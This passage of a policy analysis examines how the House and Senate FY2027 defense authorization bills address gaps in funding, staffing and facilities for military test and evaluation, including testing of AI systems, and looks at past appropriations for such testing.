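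The most important provision for funding gaps is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The services and defence agencies would have to send the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering their proposed budgets for developmental testing and for research in budget activities 6.1 to 6.3. By 31 January each year, the under secretary would certify whether each budget was adequate. The Secretary would have to tell Congress, within 15 days after the President's budget request, which budgets were found inadequate and what he proposed to do about them.

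This is close to the power that GAO suggested in February, and it would cover research into new test methods, which TRMC's existing certification of test budgets may miss. Congress would also get the list early enough to use it when writing the appropriations bills. But it does not cover operational testing and would not require the department to publish anything. As with TRMC's certification, a service could also pass with nothing set aside for AI. The under secretary would have to issue guidance on adequate spending levels, and could close part of that loophole by including a figure for AI.

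Two more provisions in the House bill address gaps in staff and facilities:

- DOT&E would have to have enough deputy directors to supervise its work, all of them from the Senior Executive Service, the government's top civilian ranks. This would restore the seniority that the office lost in 2025, though it would not provide more specialists in machine learning.
- TRMC would have 180 days to set up a digital list of test facilities that the department could use, including those owned by states, universities and companies. For each one it would give the equipment and a contact for booking range time. The bill does not require waiting times or the number of trials a range can run, so an auditor would still have to ask. TRMC would decide who gets access to the list.

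The bill would also let TRMC open regional test hubs, and would require the Secretary to set up at least one corridor in US airspace for testing small drones and training with them. Another section would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If testers could use the reports, they would have a better basis for estimates such as the 10% chance of a defect.

One House provision could make the problem of late testing worse. It would require the department to judge its civilian acquisition staff against objectives that include fast delivery and sensible risk-taking, and the results would affect promotions and bonuses. The objectives also include listening to users and stopping work that has serious technical problems, which should help testers. But producing evidence that a system works is not among them, so a manager could meet them all without paying for a proper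 test.

The U.S. Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026) relies more on withholding money. TRMC could spend only 75% of its funds for containerised test instruments until Congress received a report comparing them with unmanned vessels, including the cost of each test event. The Navy could spend only 75% of its money for Integrated Combat Systems until it had installed and demonstrated a prototype data system on a destroyer. The prototype would have to include a pipeline that automates the testing and certification of shipboard software. This is a direct way to make a programme build test tools, but the Navy might demonstrate the pipeline once and never maintain it.

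The Senate's limits also show that Congress can wait a long time for documents it requests. The research under secretary's office could spend only 85% of its travel money until the department delivered several overdue documents, including a report on war games, modelling and simulation that senators requested with the fiscal 2023 act.

The Senate would also amend last year's law on an alternative route for testing, so that one clause refers to programmes on the Software Acquisition Pathway instead of software and certain hardware. How the clause applies to the drone software could then depend on whether the army buys it as software or as part of the aircraft.

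Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, when Legal 500 reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a common version. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that work on the negotiated text was under way. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected the authorization and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If that doesn't happen before the new Congress begins in January, both bills will lapse and members will have to introduce them again.

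An authorization act does not itself fund the work it requires. The fiscal 2026 act required the Secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to write standards and test procedures for AI models, as Courtney notes, but such a team still needs staff and a budget line. To judge whether Congress has closed a gap, an analyst should look for both the requirement and the funding.

### Gaps that did get money

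A few known gaps have received money, and the results are mixed or not yet visible.

Congress added $76.25 million for testing autonomy and AI in fiscal 2023, but DOT&E was still asking for better test ranges for autonomous systems in March 2026. The money may have paid for other useful work, or the need may have grown. Without a published list of what the money was supposed to deliver, an outsider can't tell whether it was well spent.

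DARPA's SABER programme is a clearer match between a gap and a budget, because it funds the testing against attacks that its manager said was missing. Without public results, it is too early to say whether the programme has closed the gap.

The most instructive case is from fiscal 2024, when Congress gave DOT&E money to oversee more of the programmes on the fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Two years later, the office was following only 15 of about 110. An outsider can't say that the money achieved nothing without knowing how many programmes the office followed before, and the staff cuts of 2025 probably limited what it could do with the money. If the original request had included authorised positions and a target number of programmes, Congress could at least have measured the shortfall.
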